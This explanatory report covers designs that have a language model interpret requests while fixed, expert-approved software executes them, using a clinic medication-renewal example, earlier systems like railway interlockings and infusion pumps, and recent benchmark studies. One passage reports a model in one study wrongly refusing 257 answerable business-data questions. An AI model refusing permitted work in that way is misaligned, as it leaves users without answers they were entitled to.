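# Separating generative interpretation from deterministic execution in high-stakes automated workflows

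## What is separated, and the main arrangements

Some automated systems divide a task between two kinds of software. A generative model, usually a large language model (LLM, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it), interprets a person's request. Ordinary software then carries out a procedure that experts wrote, tested and approved in advance. Such designs exist for clinical advice and for factual questions about manufacturing records, among other uses. A model can handle the many ways people phrase the same need, but a fixed procedure is better suited to steps that should not vary with the phrasing, such as handling a prescription or a payment.

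### One message, from words to result

Suppose a patient types this into a clinic's website:

> Hi, only two lisinopril left, can you send more to the usual pharmacy? Been dizzy standing up this week, nearly went over on Tuesday.

Lisinopril is a common blood pressure tablet, and dizziness on standing can mean that the patient's blood pressure has dropped too far. The dizziness mentioned at the end of the message is therefore a reason not to treat this otherwise ordinary request as routine.

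The model's part is *interpretation*: turning free text or speech into a *structured request*, the named fields and values that pass from the model to the executing software. Here the fields might come out like this:

```
asks_for:         renewal
medicine:         lisinopril
tablets_left:     2
symptom:          dizziness on standing
symptom_started:  this week
near_fall:        yes
```

Computer scientists have long called this kind of work natural language understanding, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as mapping unstructured language onto a format a computer can act on.

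The clinic also has a *procedure library*, a set of procedures that its experts have written, tested and approved before use. One of them covers symptoms in patients who take blood pressure medicine. The software looks up the active prescription and the last blood pressure reading, finds "yes" in the near-fall field, holds the renewal and books a nurse's call for the same day. This is *execution*, which means carrying out a fixed procedure on a structured request. The nurse's call is an *escalation*, which passes the case to a person or to a stricter level of review. If the patient had written only "need more of the white ones", *abstention* would have been better. The system would then decline to choose a procedure and either ask a question or hand the case over.

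Two kinds of error can occur between the words and the result. A *selection error* is choosing the wrong procedure for the case. If the system picks the plain renewal procedure, the software correctly confirms the prescription, contacts the pharmacy and sends the tablets, but the person receiving them may need a lower dose. An *input error* is entering a wrong value in the right procedure. If the near-fall field incorrectly contains "no", the symptom procedure might offer an ordinary appointment next week.

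Sometimes the library has nothing suitable to choose. A patient asks how to time the tablets during a month of fasting, say, and nobody at the clinic ever wrote a procedure for that. *Coverage* is the share of real requests for which the library holds a suitable procedure. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of systems that interpret requests to computer networks, give a formula that keeps this apart from the quality of the choice. For each request, take the set of outputs the system may return and the set of outputs that would be acceptable. Let *K* equal 1 when the two sets share at least one member, and 0 otherwise. Then, as long as *K* is sometimes 1,

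$$\Pr(\text{acceptable choice}) = \Pr(K=1)\times\Pr(\text{acceptable choice}\mid K=1)$$

When *K* is 0, no permitted choice can be right, no matter how good the model is. To use invented figures, if acceptable options exist for 80% of requests and the system chooses well in 95% of those, 76% of all requests end with an acceptable choice. A better model can choose well more often, but increasing the share of requests that have acceptable options takes experts and more procedures.

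However, *K* can be 1 even for the question about fasting if "pass this to a nurse" is a permitted output and the clinic counts it as acceptable. A system with an empty library that sent every message to a nurse could then score perfectly on *K* while having zero coverage in the sense above.

### The same answer and the right answer

The model may fill in the fields differently if it is given the patient's message twice. An LLM produces its output in small pieces and normally draws each one at random from a set of weighted candidates. Even with the random draw switched off, the output can change with the load on the server, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* lists the wording of the instructions, the settings and chance as sources of variation that set LLMs apart from rule-based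 systems. A phrase like "nearly went over" would probably be handled inconsistently, recorded as a near-fall in one run and left out in another.

Execution, by contrast, is *deterministic*, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input and stored state. If a new blood pressure reading arrives overnight, the symptom procedure may give a different result in the morning and still be deterministic, because the stored state has changed. *From Question to Evidence* (Bray, Green and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for answering questions about company records and lists what must stay fixed to guarantee that a repeat run matches the first: the data, access rights, definitions of terms, policy, programs and rules for handling numbers. The guarantee applies only after the system has accepted an interpretation, so if the model has misread the question, every run will repeat the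 error.

Claims of determinism therefore need to specify which part of a system they cover. *PlanCompiler* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes a plan and a compiler turns it into a program. The paper claims determinism only for the compiler, meaning that the same valid plan and input files always yield an identical program. Similarly, the clinic's system as a whole can still vary, but the variation enters at interpretation, where staff know to look for it.

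Deterministic execution can still be wrong. *Clinical decision support* (CDS) is software that gives clinicians or patients recommendations about care. Rule-based CDS does this by applying written if-then rules. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* describes an alert meant for smokers who were not receiving any medicine to help them quit. The rule identified such medicines by ingredient, including varenicline. When a new varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes was added to the hospital's drug database, the alert stopped firing for smokers who used the spray, because the rule counted them as already in treatment. The system used no model and no randomness. A fault like this affects every patient who fits the pattern, but once someone notices it, engineers can reproduce it at will and test the repair.

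### Five arrangements

Systems differ in how much of the next step they leave to the model. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), a paper on assigning customs codes to goods, places research on LLM agents along a similar axis, from free planning to fixed stages. This report adds purely rule-based software and distinguishes five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who decides the next step | What the model supplies |
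|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | Written rules | Nothing; there is no model |
| Rules pick the procedure | Written rules, working from the model's fields | A structured request |
| Model picks from a list | The model, within a closed list | The name of a procedure, often with its inputs |
| Program calls the model | A fixed program, which may branch on the model's answers | Answers to set questions |
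| Runtime planning | The model, step after step | Actions |

**Rules alone.** The software can do little with the patient's sentences, so the clinic has the patient do the interpreting, using a form on its website. The patient chooses a medicine, ticks "renew", and answers yes or no to "any new symptoms?". A patient who doesn't connect the dizziness with the tablets ticks "no", and the renewal goes through. Anything typed in the comments box waits for a member of staff to read it.

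**Rules determine the procedure.** The model returns only the six fields. A written rule sends any request that combines a symptom with a blood pressure medicine to the symptom procedure. Bray and colleagues divide the work the same way. Their model puts the user's question into agreed terms but never names a program. A deterministic policy then maps those terms to one approved program, asks for clarification or rejects the request. When no rule covers a request, the system reports a gap in coverage.

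Some clinical systems use this arrangement too. *Prototyping and evaluation of a clinical decision support system in long-term care* describes a German nursing-home prototype in which the model extracts a predefined set of mobility indicators from care notes and makes no suggestions about care. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, the system extracts facts from free-text patient descriptions and passes them to a reasoning engine, which applies rules from British clinical guidelines. An LLM also converted the guidelines into those rules beforehand, which is a separate risk. Even when the model doesn't choose the procedure, its mistakes can lead to the wrong choice. If it misses the dizziness and leaves the symptom field empty, the rule will pick the renewal procedure.

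**The model picks from a list.** Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Finite State Machine–Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation Improves Expert-Rated Acceptability*, built a chatbot this way for cancer patients who look after a long-term catheter at home. Its library holds 30 consultation procedures, each with fixed states and fixed transitions between them. The model receives the patient's message and the list of procedures, and returns the identifier of one procedure and a confidence score. If the score is 0.8 or above, the software runs that procedure. If it is lower, the model writes an answer using passages from the hospital's teaching materials.

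That fallback keeps the conversation going, but it gives the least constrained treatment to the requests that are hardest for the model to match to a procedure. A clinic could abstain instead. It could also set a *policy floor*, a minimum level of caution that is computed by rules and that the model's choice cannot lower. For the patient with two tablets left, the floor might require that any message containing "dizzy" from someone on blood pressure medicine reach a nurse the same day, whichever procedure the model picks.

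**The program calls the model.** The clinic's engineers write one script for all messages about medicines. It fetches the prescription, asks the model whether the message reports a new symptom, and if so asks whether the patient fell or nearly fell. It then branches on the answers, books the call and has the model draft a reply. The model cannot skip a question, because the script controls which ones are asked, but it can still answer wrongly. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) describes this division in general terms, with source code controlling the order of steps, the branches and the use of tools. *LLM-in-the-Loop execution of clinical quality language* (Eapen, Adaramewa and Li, 2026) applies it to an existing standard for writing clinical rules, which works only on coded data. When a rule refers to free-text notes, the paper's engine asks a model the question, gets back "true" or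 "false", and carries on with the rule.

This arrangement can be hard to distinguish from the previous one. In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that looping and branching belong in the program, but they allow the program to query the model for which stage should come next. If the program does little else, the model is in effect choosing the next stage from a list.

**Runtime planning.** The model devises the sequence of steps itself while handling the request, using instructions and tools the clinic supplies. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such systems, offers 15 tools covering appointments, prescriptions, video consultations and patient profiles. With tools like these, the model might ask about Tuesday's near-fall, check the last reading and arrange an urgent call, or it might renew the prescription first and bring up the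 dizziness afterwards. Bray and colleagues, who also compared their design with runtime planning by experiment, point out that a model free to choose between two deterministic procedures may not choose the same one each time. The model's decision to renew a prescription may therefore vary even if the renewal procedure always runs the same way.

A program and a planning model can use the same tools. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of a company's in-house system, describes a configuration setting that determines whether the model or a script coordinates the work, with the same tools and data in both cases.

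Other sources use different terms for these arrangements. *Building effective agents*, published by the AI company Anthropic in 2024, distinguishes "workflows", in which models and tools follow predefined code paths, from "agents", in which the model directs its own process. Much later writing echoes this distinction. Under these definitions, systems that plan at runtime are agents, and the three arrangements that combine a model with fixed control are workflows. Picking from a list is close to the pattern Anthropic calls routing. *Workflow as Knowledge* (Quinto, Rozzi and Zanitti, 2026) instead labels individual operations, using "derive" for deterministic computation and "infer" for a model's judgment. Li and colleagues also classify each step separately, which suits real systems better than a single label does. The catheter chatbot, for example, picks from a list, follows fixed states,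 and then has a model reword each reply in friendlier language.

### What makes a workflow high-stakes

In this report, a workflow is high-stakes if a wrong result can injure someone or cause serious loss, if nobody can undo the result, or if someone is legally accountable for it. The lisinopril request meets all three conditions.

An automated workflow can cause harm without a technical fault. Vatanparvar and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical agents that receive the same request and make correct tool calls with valid values. One books an appointment without asking how bad the symptoms are. The other asks, notices a possible drug interaction and moves the patient to an urgent consultation. Both agents score the same on workflow accuracy.

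A single step can determine whether an action is reversible. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of public automation templates, contrasts a workflow that saves a model's email as a draft with one that sends it. The text may be identical, but someone can still reconsider the draft before it goes out. Similarly, a clinic can cancel a prescription renewal until the patient collects the tablets, but canceling it is no use after the patient has swallowed them.

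Legal duty is partly independent of the other two. The law generally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, and they are responsible for what they authorise. A clinic may therefore need to show who made a decision and on what grounds, even if the patient came to no harm. Similarly, a wrong customs code on a shipment of shoes hurts nobody, and the importer can often correct it later, but the importer is still responsible for the declaration.

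## Earlier systems in which people chose and machines executed

Railways, ambulance services, hospitals and airlines divided work this way before language models could take part. A trained person interprets the situation and selects an action, and equipment or software carries it out. People misread situations too, so the records of these systems show what happens when a machine correctly carries out a wrong choice.

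| System | Interpreter | Fixed part | What the machine refuses | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway interlocking | Signaller | Routes, and the conditions for each | A route that conflicts with another | A safe route to the wrong place |
| Emergency call triage | Call handler | Questions, and the outcomes they lead to | An outcome outside the protocol | Wrong complaint, wrong answer, missing question |
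| Infusion pump with a drug library | Nurse | Dose limits for each drug | A dose beyond a hard limit | Wrong drug entry, wrong dose within the limits, library bypassed |
| Autopilot | Pilot | How the aircraft flies in each mode | Settings outside the mode's range | Wrong mode or wrong value |

### Railways: requesting a route

An interlocking is the equipment that links a railway's signals to its points, the movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another. Suppose a train is waiting at a red signal outside a small station, and the signaller wants to send it to platform 2. On a typical control panel, the signaller presses one button for the signal and another for the platform. The interlocking then checks the conditions that engineers set for that route when they designed the system. No conflicting route may be in use, and sensors on the rails must show that the track ahead is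 empty. If either condition fails, the signal stays red and the points don't move.

If both conditions hold, motors move the points, detectors confirm that the rails are fully in position, and the equipment locks them. The signal changes only after the points are locked. They stay locked until the train has passed, so a signaller who changes their mind cannot move them under the train. The same two buttons may work at 10:04 and do nothing at 10:05, because another train has arrived and the stored state has changed.

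The interlocking has no information about where the train ought to go. If the signaller routes it to the wrong platform while its passengers wait on platform 3, the interlocking allows the mistake, causing a delay and annoying some people. Selection errors rarely do less harm than that. The main danger is two trains on the same piece of track. That danger doesn't depend on what the trains are for, so equipment can prevent it without information about the signaller's purpose. This protection lapses when the equipment fails and staff have to authorise trains verbally to pass red signals. Medicine has few dangers this simple, because the same wait may be harmless for one caller and fatal for another.

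### Emergency calls: picking a complaint

Ambulance services in England must triage emergency calls with an approved system. NHS England (2026) lists two, the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS) and NHS Pathways. The 111 telephone line, for urgent problems that are not emergencies, also uses NHS Pathways.

In MPDS, the call handler listens to the caller's opening account and picks a "chief complaint", such as chest pain or a fall. The software then supplies the questions for that complaint. IAED Journal's *Critical Decision Points* says that most calls also depend on the handler later, for the final code and the choice of instructions to read to the caller. NHS Pathways takes the handler through linked sequences of questions until they reach a symptom that the answers cannot safely rule out. The software then specifies what kind of service the caller needs and how soon. *An analysis of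 NHS 111 demand for primary care services* explains that the handlers are not clinicians, though clinicians can advise them or take over.

A Belgian study breaks down wrong choices in unusual detail. Belgium's 1733 line directs out-of-hours callers to a general practitioner (GP), an ambulance or a later appointment, and its operators follow digital protocols. For *The implementation of the nationwide out-of-hours phone number 1733 in Belgium* (2021), Schoenmakers, Delmeiren and colleagues drew up to 15 random calls from each of 18 primary care protocols and had GPs audit them. The GPs judged that operators had used the correct protocol in 126 of 202 calls (62%). In 48 calls (24%) the operator had missed a keyword, and in 13 (6%) no suitable protocol existed. Because rare protocols count as heavily as common ones in this sample, 62% is not the rate for the line as a whole.

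Most of the wrong protocol choices did not change the level of care. In 57 calls the protocol was wrong but the level of care was right, and in 18 both were wrong. The auditors would have sent 46 callers (23%) to a different level of care, 22 of them to a higher one. Subtracting the 18 calls where both were wrong leaves more than half of those 46 on the right protocol. Some of those were probably input errors.

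In the study, GPs on duty also judged 250 patients as they arrived and agreed with the operator's choice of care level for 94.4% of them. That looks much better, but it covers only patients whom the operators had sent to the GP service, so it excludes any caller wrongly told to wait for a regular appointment.

Handlers can identify some complaints more easily than others. *Outcome Accuracy of the Emergency Medical Dispatcher's Initial Selection* (Clawson, Scott and colleagues, 2013) found that only 3.6% of patients whom MPDS handlers had placed on the diabetic protocol lacked a confirmed history of diabetes. Cardiac arrest is harder to identify. *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* examined calls about 184 patients taken to one English hospital. In 80% of cases the caller described unconsciousness together with absent, ineffective or noisy breathing, but handlers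 dispatched only 73% as cardiac arrests. A report of "not breathing" nearly quadrupled the odds of recognition, while a report of "breathing" cut them by about 70%. People in cardiac arrest may gasp, so a relative may honestly report that the patient is breathing.

Sometimes the handler records the right fact and then picks a protocol that contradicts it. IAED Journal's *Protocol 26* describes a review in which nearly all centers had at least a few such cases. Handlers entered "unconscious" at the start of the call and then used the protocol for a generally sick person. A simple rule comparing the two entries could catch this mismatch.

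#### Where unclear cases go

Operators also need a category for calls that fit no protocol, but it can hide selection errors and gaps in coverage. In a trial of the first Belgian protocols, operators assigned 30% of calls to "unclear problem", although only about 12% of those were truly unclear. The designers then added protocols, retrained the operators and renamed the category "unwell for no clear reason", and its share of calls fell to about 6.5%. Auditors who listened to 164 of the remaining calls still found that operators had missed a keyword in 31% and that no suitable protocol existed for 23%. The missing protocols included those for fever in adults, breast problems and high blood pressure.

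A vague code can be worse for the patient than a wrong one. In Danish data from *Medical dispatchers recognise substantial amount of acute stroke during emergency calls*, dispatchers used the code "unclear problem" for 47% of the strokes they failed to recognize. Of those patients, 35% got the highest-priority response. Based on the paper's counts, the figure was 69% for unrecognized strokes given any other code.

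MPDS limits the damage from some wrong choices by making related protocols overlap. According to IAED Journal's *Quality Considerations*, the protocols for chest pain and heart problems have the same first four codes at one of the high priority levels. A handler who picks "heart problems" for a caller with chest discomfort breaks the selection rules, but the patient may get the same ambulance just as fast.

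#### Errors in the questions themselves

Even if handlers chose flawlessly, the errors that experts wrote into the protocols would remain. In a Swedish simulation, *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy*, 53 call handlers each took 26 calls from trained simulated patients, half under an established protocol and half under a new prototype. They chose the correct priority in 54% of calls with the established protocol and 48% with the prototype. They identified 83% of the most urgent cases with the established protocol and 54% with the prototype. Unfamiliarity with the prototype may explain some of the difference, but the handlers and the six types of complaint were the same under both protocols.

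Coroners in England have found similar problems in real cases. NHS Pathways did not ask whether a caller's bleeding was under control, according to the *Kenneth Cully Prevention of future deaths report* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). In the case described in the *Joseph Miller Prevention of future deaths report* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2024), one ambulance service followed its pathway and downgraded a call after hearing that the patient had stopped fitting. The inquest heard that a neighboring service's pathway would not have lowered the call to that category. Handlers at the two services could therefore interpret such a call the same way but send help at different speeds. The *Theo Tuikubulau Prevention of Future Deaths Report* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), on a three-year-old who died of sepsis, raises the same concern about breathing problems under MPDS and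 NHS Pathways. HSJ's *Young children among 11 deaths sparking concerns over 111/999 software* counted 11 coroners' reports since 2015 with safety concerns about NHS Pathways. Because coroners see only deaths, this count shows what kinds of fault occur but does not give an error rate.

Larger datasets give error rates, but they usually don't separate the handler's errors from the software's. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* followed 40,261 people who called 111. Of the 1,200 who died or needed organ support within 30 days, 310 had been advised to look after themselves or have a non-urgent assessment, though some may have become seriously ill only after the call. Whether triage overestimates or underestimates urgency varies by complaint. In *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system*, paramedics judged about nine in ten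 urgent dispatches for falls and abdominal pain to be non-urgent, while more than 10% of calls for heart problems and overdoses were under-triaged. All these percentages are rough, and *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a systematic review of 18 studies, rated the overall evidence low or very low.

### Infusion pumps: selecting a drug

An infusion pump delivers fluid or medicine into a patient's vein at a set rate. A "smart" pump also holds a drug library, a list of medicines with dose limits that each hospital sets for itself. *Implementation of Smart Infusion Pumps* lists the library among the pump's safety features, which also include sensors for air bubbles and blocked lines. The nurse selects the medicine from the library and types in the dose. If the dose passes a soft limit, the pump shows an alert that the nurse can override. If it passes a hard limit, the pump will not start.

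An ordinary infusion pump cannot detect which drug is in the bag. If a nurse hangs one drug and selects another, the pump applies the wrong drug's limits. Even when the nurse selects the right drug, the pump will accept a 5 typed in place of a 2 if the drug library allows 1 to 10 units.

The nurse can also skip the library and simply set a flow rate. How often that happens varies a great deal:

- In a neonatal unit, staff ran 11–16% of infusions outside the library, according to *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*.
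- *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* puts library use at roughly 65–80% in the first year, which leaves 20–35% outside it.
- A study summarized in *Attributes of errors, facilitators, and barriers related to rate control* recorded failure to use the smart pump or its library in 11.7% of cases before a program of improvements and 11.4% after it.

In *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026) use 95% as the dividing line between institutions with high and low drug library use. Their data cover 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions. All the authors work for the pump maker Baxter.

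The neonatal nurses said they bypassed the library because it offered too few intravenous fluids to match the ones they were giving. This gap in coverage may be harmful, because fluids are easy to get wrong. *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* found errors in 18.5% of maintenance fluid infusions in English hospitals, compared with 6.9% of drug infusions.

In other cases, the library had an entry, but its limits were too tight. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* describes a hospital where staff outside intensive care bypassed the library 34% of the time. The hospital loosened some limits to reduce needless alerts. Everyone used the library in its six intensive care units, where pharmacists and nurses could see immediately when someone had programmed an infusion outside it.

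### Autopilots: setting a descent

On the evening of January 20, 1992, Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320, was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. The pilot could set the autopilot's descent as a rate in feet per minute, in vertical speed mode, or as a slope in degrees, in flight path angle mode. Both modes used the same knob and small display window, and a separate button switched between them. A descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "33", and a slope of 3.3 degrees as "3.3".

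The captain had briefed a slope of 3.3 degrees, which at the normal approach speed meant losing about 800 feet per minute. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain about 45 seconds later. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died.

The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) does not establish with certainty why the aircraft descended so fast. The Commission concluded that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode and considered two explanations "quite probable". One is a selection error, in which the crew believed they were in angle mode because they had forgotten to switch or had pressed the wrong button. The other is an input error, in which they meant to use vertical speed mode but dialed in 33 because it was the number from the briefing. The Commission considered a fault in the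 control panel very improbable but could not rule it out. If either probable explanation is right, the autopilot flew what the crew had set.

A descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute is acceptable higher up, so there was no reason for the autopilot to reject the setting. About eight minutes before the crash, the same aircraft had been descending at 4,800 feet per minute. A limit on the descent rate would have had to depend on height above the ground to distinguish a safe setting from a fatal one.

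The crew could have noticed the error from the steep descent, the nose-down attitude or the rising speed. But both pilots were new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours on it, and they were concentrating on lining up with the runway. The digits in the window were three times the size of the letters that showed the mode, and the main flight display did not repeat the selected descent value. The Commission criticized the crew's cross-checking, but in its *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface* (1993) it accepted that no amount of training could rule out such lapses and asked for a display that nobody could misread. *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, notes that a later version of the display shows the full figure, "-3300".

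The aircraft also lacked a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to the ground, whatever mode the pilot has chosen. Air Inter had tested early versions in 1976 and 1977 and rejected them largely because of false alarms. In the United States, the regulator made the system compulsory in 1975. In the five years before that, large airliners there had flown into the ground while under control an average of 2.8 times a year. From then until 1989, there were never more than two such accidents in a year, and most years had none. The Commission did not conclude that a warning would have saved Flight 148.

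### What carries over to a model, and what does not

A check is stronger if it does not depend on the selection it is checking. Track sensors and ground proximity alarms are independent in this way because they measure where the train or aircraft is. The pump's dose limits depend on which drug was entered, so a wrong entry also brings up the wrong limits. To avoid the same problem, the clinic's policy floor for the lisinopril patient should search the message itself for "dizzy" rather than the model's symptom field.

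Overlap between procedures is useful here too. If the clinic's plain renewal procedure also asked about dizziness before releasing blood pressure tablets, picking it by mistake would matter less. The drawback is that experts must keep the same question up to date in several places. False alarms are also likely to cause trouble. If nurses get a call request for every message containing "dizzy", including "no longer dizzy", they may start to skim the requests.

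When a fluid isn't in the library, a nurse can run the pump without the library, and the pump can record that, so pharmacists can count the gaps. A model that must return one name from a closed list will pick one even when none is suitable, and the log will show an ordinary run of an approved procedure. Unless the designers add abstention to the list, gaps in coverage will look like selection errors, if anyone notices them at all. Judging by the Belgian and Danish figures, they should also track how often the model abstains and what happens to those cases.

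People can notice that a procedure doesn't suit the case even while they follow it. In interviews for *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, dispatchers said they regarded the protocol as mandatory, so they sent ambulances even when they thought them unnecessary. Following it also protected them against complaints. Their judgment didn't change the outcome, but they could tell a supervisor about the mismatch afterwards. A model that returns only six fields can't report a doubt unless the designers add a field for it, and the model may not fill that field in reliably.

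A call handler also has to decide on the spot. IAED Journal's *Common Sense and Case Review* reminds reviewers that they can pause and look things up, while the dispatcher could not. Software can run the same message through a model several times before acting. Engineers can also test the model on thousands of old messages before using it on new ones, whereas no hospital could test a new nurse that way.

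A model's mistakes can also spread more widely than a person's. A handler who tends to miss a certain keyword misses it only on their own calls, and a colleague on the next shift may catch it. If a hundred clinics use the same model with the same instructions, they are likely to make the same mistakes, and a new version can change the model's choices at all of them overnight. A correction can reach them just as quickly, but someone has to find the error first, without colleagues whose different habits would have helped reveal it.

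## Deciding which choices to leave to the model

One message can contain several decisions, and they don't all suit the same decision-maker. To divide them, the clinic's team can ask four questions about each one:

- Does an approved method for making the decision already exist?
- Can staff state its inputs as fields, such as a number, a date or a yes-or-no answer?
- How bad would an error be, and could anyone undo it?
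- Does the decision need language at all?

If an approved method exists and its inputs are structured fields, software should make the decision, even when an error would be minor. A model that applies the same method can only match the software or get it wrong. If the method exists but its inputs are in free text, the model can extract them and software can apply the method. If nobody has approved a method, who should decide depends on the possible harm. A model can draft something that a person can still discard, but a person should decide on anything dangerous or irreversible.

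For the lisinopril patient, the answers might look like this:

| Decision | Approved method? | Inputs are fields? | Needs language? | If it goes wrong | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the message report a symptom? | No rule covers every phrasing | No | Yes | A missed warning | Model, above a policy floor |
| Which procedure applies? | Yes | Yes, once the model has filled them in | No | The wrong procedure runs | Written rule |
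| Is the last blood pressure reading too low? | Yes | Yes | No | An unsafe renewal | Written rule |
| How should the reply explain the delay? | No | No | Yes | Some confusion | Model |
| How should the patient time tablets while fasting? | No | Partly | Yes | Possible injury | Nurse |

These answers can change. If nurses keep giving the same advice about fasting, the clinic can approve that advice and add a procedure for it.

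### A dosing decision that needs no language

People on hemodialysis, which filters the blood when the kidneys have failed, often become anemic. Clinicians give them intravenous iron and a drug that stimulates red blood cell production, and adjust the doses of both based on blood tests. *A deterministic large language model (LLM) framework* (Arriola-Montenegro, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2025) describes AnemiaCare HD, a GPT-based system that recommends these doses under one institution's protocol.

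The model receives six inputs: the hemoglobin level, how fast it is changing, whether it is rising or falling, two measures of iron (ferritin and transferrin saturation) and the current dose of the drug. With a loosely worded prompt, its recommendations matched the protocol exactly in 96 of 300 simulated cases (32%). Some of the errors were dangerous, such as recommending iron for patients who already had too much. The team then added the protocol's rules, safety checks and a fixed output format to the prompt, and the model matched the protocol in all of another 300 cases.

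Much of that improvement probably comes from having the rules at all, since no model could guess one institution's exact dose steps. A perfect score on 300 cases is also consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1%, even if real patients resembled the simulated ones.

This system doesn't separate interpretation from execution, although the paper calls it deterministic. On every run, the model compares the numbers with the thresholds and works out the dose. The team turned off random sampling, fixed the model version and restricted the output to a template. Those measures make the output more consistent, but the model still has to apply rules written as text.

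Ordinary software could apply them instead, because five of the six inputs are numbers and the other is "rising" or "falling". The iron rules fit in a few lines:

```
ferritin over 1,200                        -> stop iron
ferritin under 200,   saturation under 20% -> 200 mg at each of 5 treatments
ferritin 200-800,     saturation 20-29%    -> 100 mg every week
ferritin 801-1,200,   saturation 20-35%    -> 100 mg every 4 weeks
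ferritin 801-1,200,   saturation over 35%  -> stop iron
anything else                              -> ask a nephrologist
```

The last line is an addition to the published rules, which give no action for some patients, such as one with a ferritin of 500 and a saturation of 15%. A programmer would probably notice the gap and ask a nephrologist, whereas a model might fill it with something plausible. Coding the drug rules would raise another question, because the protocol allows a dose change only once every two weeks and the six inputs don't include the date of the last change.

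Arriola-Montenegro and colleagues concede that a classical rule engine could in theory apply the protocol, but they argue that the model can also explain a recommendation in clinical language, ask for missing values and write a narrative for auditors. Those are reasonable jobs for a language model, but it could do all of them alongside a program that computes the dose.

### Fixed programs against runtime planning

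Bray and colleagues tested what happens when a model has to work out a method that experts have already approved. They used eleven questions about synthetic manufacturing records, including counts, rates and rankings with ties. Three small open models (8 billion parameters) planned their own database queries, with up to eight tool calls each. In the alternative design, one of these models only interpreted the question, and a deterministic policy ran the approved program.

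A run counted as exact only if it produced the right value, the right supporting records and the right labels for those records, on both the original data and four altered versions of the database. None of the 330 planning runs met this standard, while all 110 runs of the fixed design did.

Misread questions don't explain the gap. In half of the runs, every system received the correct interpretation in advance, and the planners still scored 0 of 165. Most planning runs never produced a final query, because 220 ended in rejection and 55 used up their tool calls. The other 55 returned a query, and five of them correctly counted 17 records. Those five still mislabeled the evidence, and their query returned no row for an empty population.

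This comparison favors the fixed design more than real use would, because every question already had an approved program. When the researchers supplied the interpretation, the fixed design used no model, so its 55 successes show only that the programs were correct. The other 55 came from asking the same eleven questions five times each. Bray and colleagues acknowledge that larger models or a different planning setup could do better. The experiment is good evidence against asking a small model to reinvent a known method, but it provides little evidence about the strongest current models.

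*Blueprint First, Model Second* tests a larger model on a harder task. In the TravelPlanner benchmark, a system must build an itinerary that meets the traveler's explicit requirements, such as a budget, and common-sense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. With Claude Sonnet 4 in both systems, a fixed program that called the model for set tasks satisfied every constraint in 35.56% of plans, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS, a system of several cooperating model agents.

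The fixed program did better than ATLAS mainly where its engineers had turned rules into code. It satisfied all the common-sense rules in 54.44% of plans, against 31.00% for ATLAS. It did slightly worse on the traveler's explicit requirements (38.89% against 42.00%) because the engineers had coded less of that checking.

The paper also reports 11 violations of common-sense rules for the fixed program and 275 for ATLAS, but these counts are hard to reconcile with the pass rates. If 54.44% of 1,000 plans broke no common-sense rule, about 456 plans broke at least one. The fixed program's pass rates also correspond to whole numbers of plans out of 180, the size of the benchmark's validation set, rather than out of the 1,000 test tasks, so the two systems may not have been tested on the same tasks. ATLAS had fewer violations of explicit requirements, with 265 against the fixed program's 336.

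The fixed program might have won only because it contained more of the rules. To check this, the researchers added the same rules to the prompts of ATLAS and two other agent systems and ran them on 100 tasks. The best of the three scored 24.5, while the fixed program scored 37.2. The written rules helped, but the agents could still fail to follow them. The program removed restaurants already used from the list before the model chose.

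The gap was smaller with a stronger model. On five-day trips with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed program passed 40% of tasks and ATLAS passed 35%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both date from 2025, so the gap could be even smaller with current models.

### When the model still has to fill in the fields

A structured request leaves the model less to do, but the model can still fill it in wrongly. *SemPlan* (Teixeira, 2026) compared four designs on 1,200 questions about business data, in English and Portuguese, using the same model throughout. In one, the model wrote queries directly in SQL, the standard database language. In another, it filled in a structured request with fields such as the measure, filters, time period and sorting, and software built the query.

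| | Direct SQL | Structured request |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 22.25% | 25.67% |
| Correct handling of policy | 43.67% | 37.33% |
| Unsafe or invalid result | 31.00% | 60.58% |
| Questions wrongly refused | 257 | 19 |

The structured request produced slightly more correct answers than direct SQL but handled policy less well. Its high rate of unsafe or invalid results equals the share of runs that ended in an error, 727 of 1,200, which suggests the software mostly stopped bad requests instead of running them. With direct SQL, the model avoided some errors by refusing far more questions that it should have answered.

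Structured requests did poorly here, while Bray and colleagues' design made no mistakes. Teixeira's questions were more varied and included ambiguous, adversarial and multi-turn cases. The form of the request probably matters too. A model that must supply the measure, grouping, filters, comparison and sort order is still designing much of the analysis. If the clinic's model had to assemble a treatment plan from twenty fields, its structured request wouldn't be much safer than free planning. A request with a few fields that lead to a complete approved procedure leaves less room for error.

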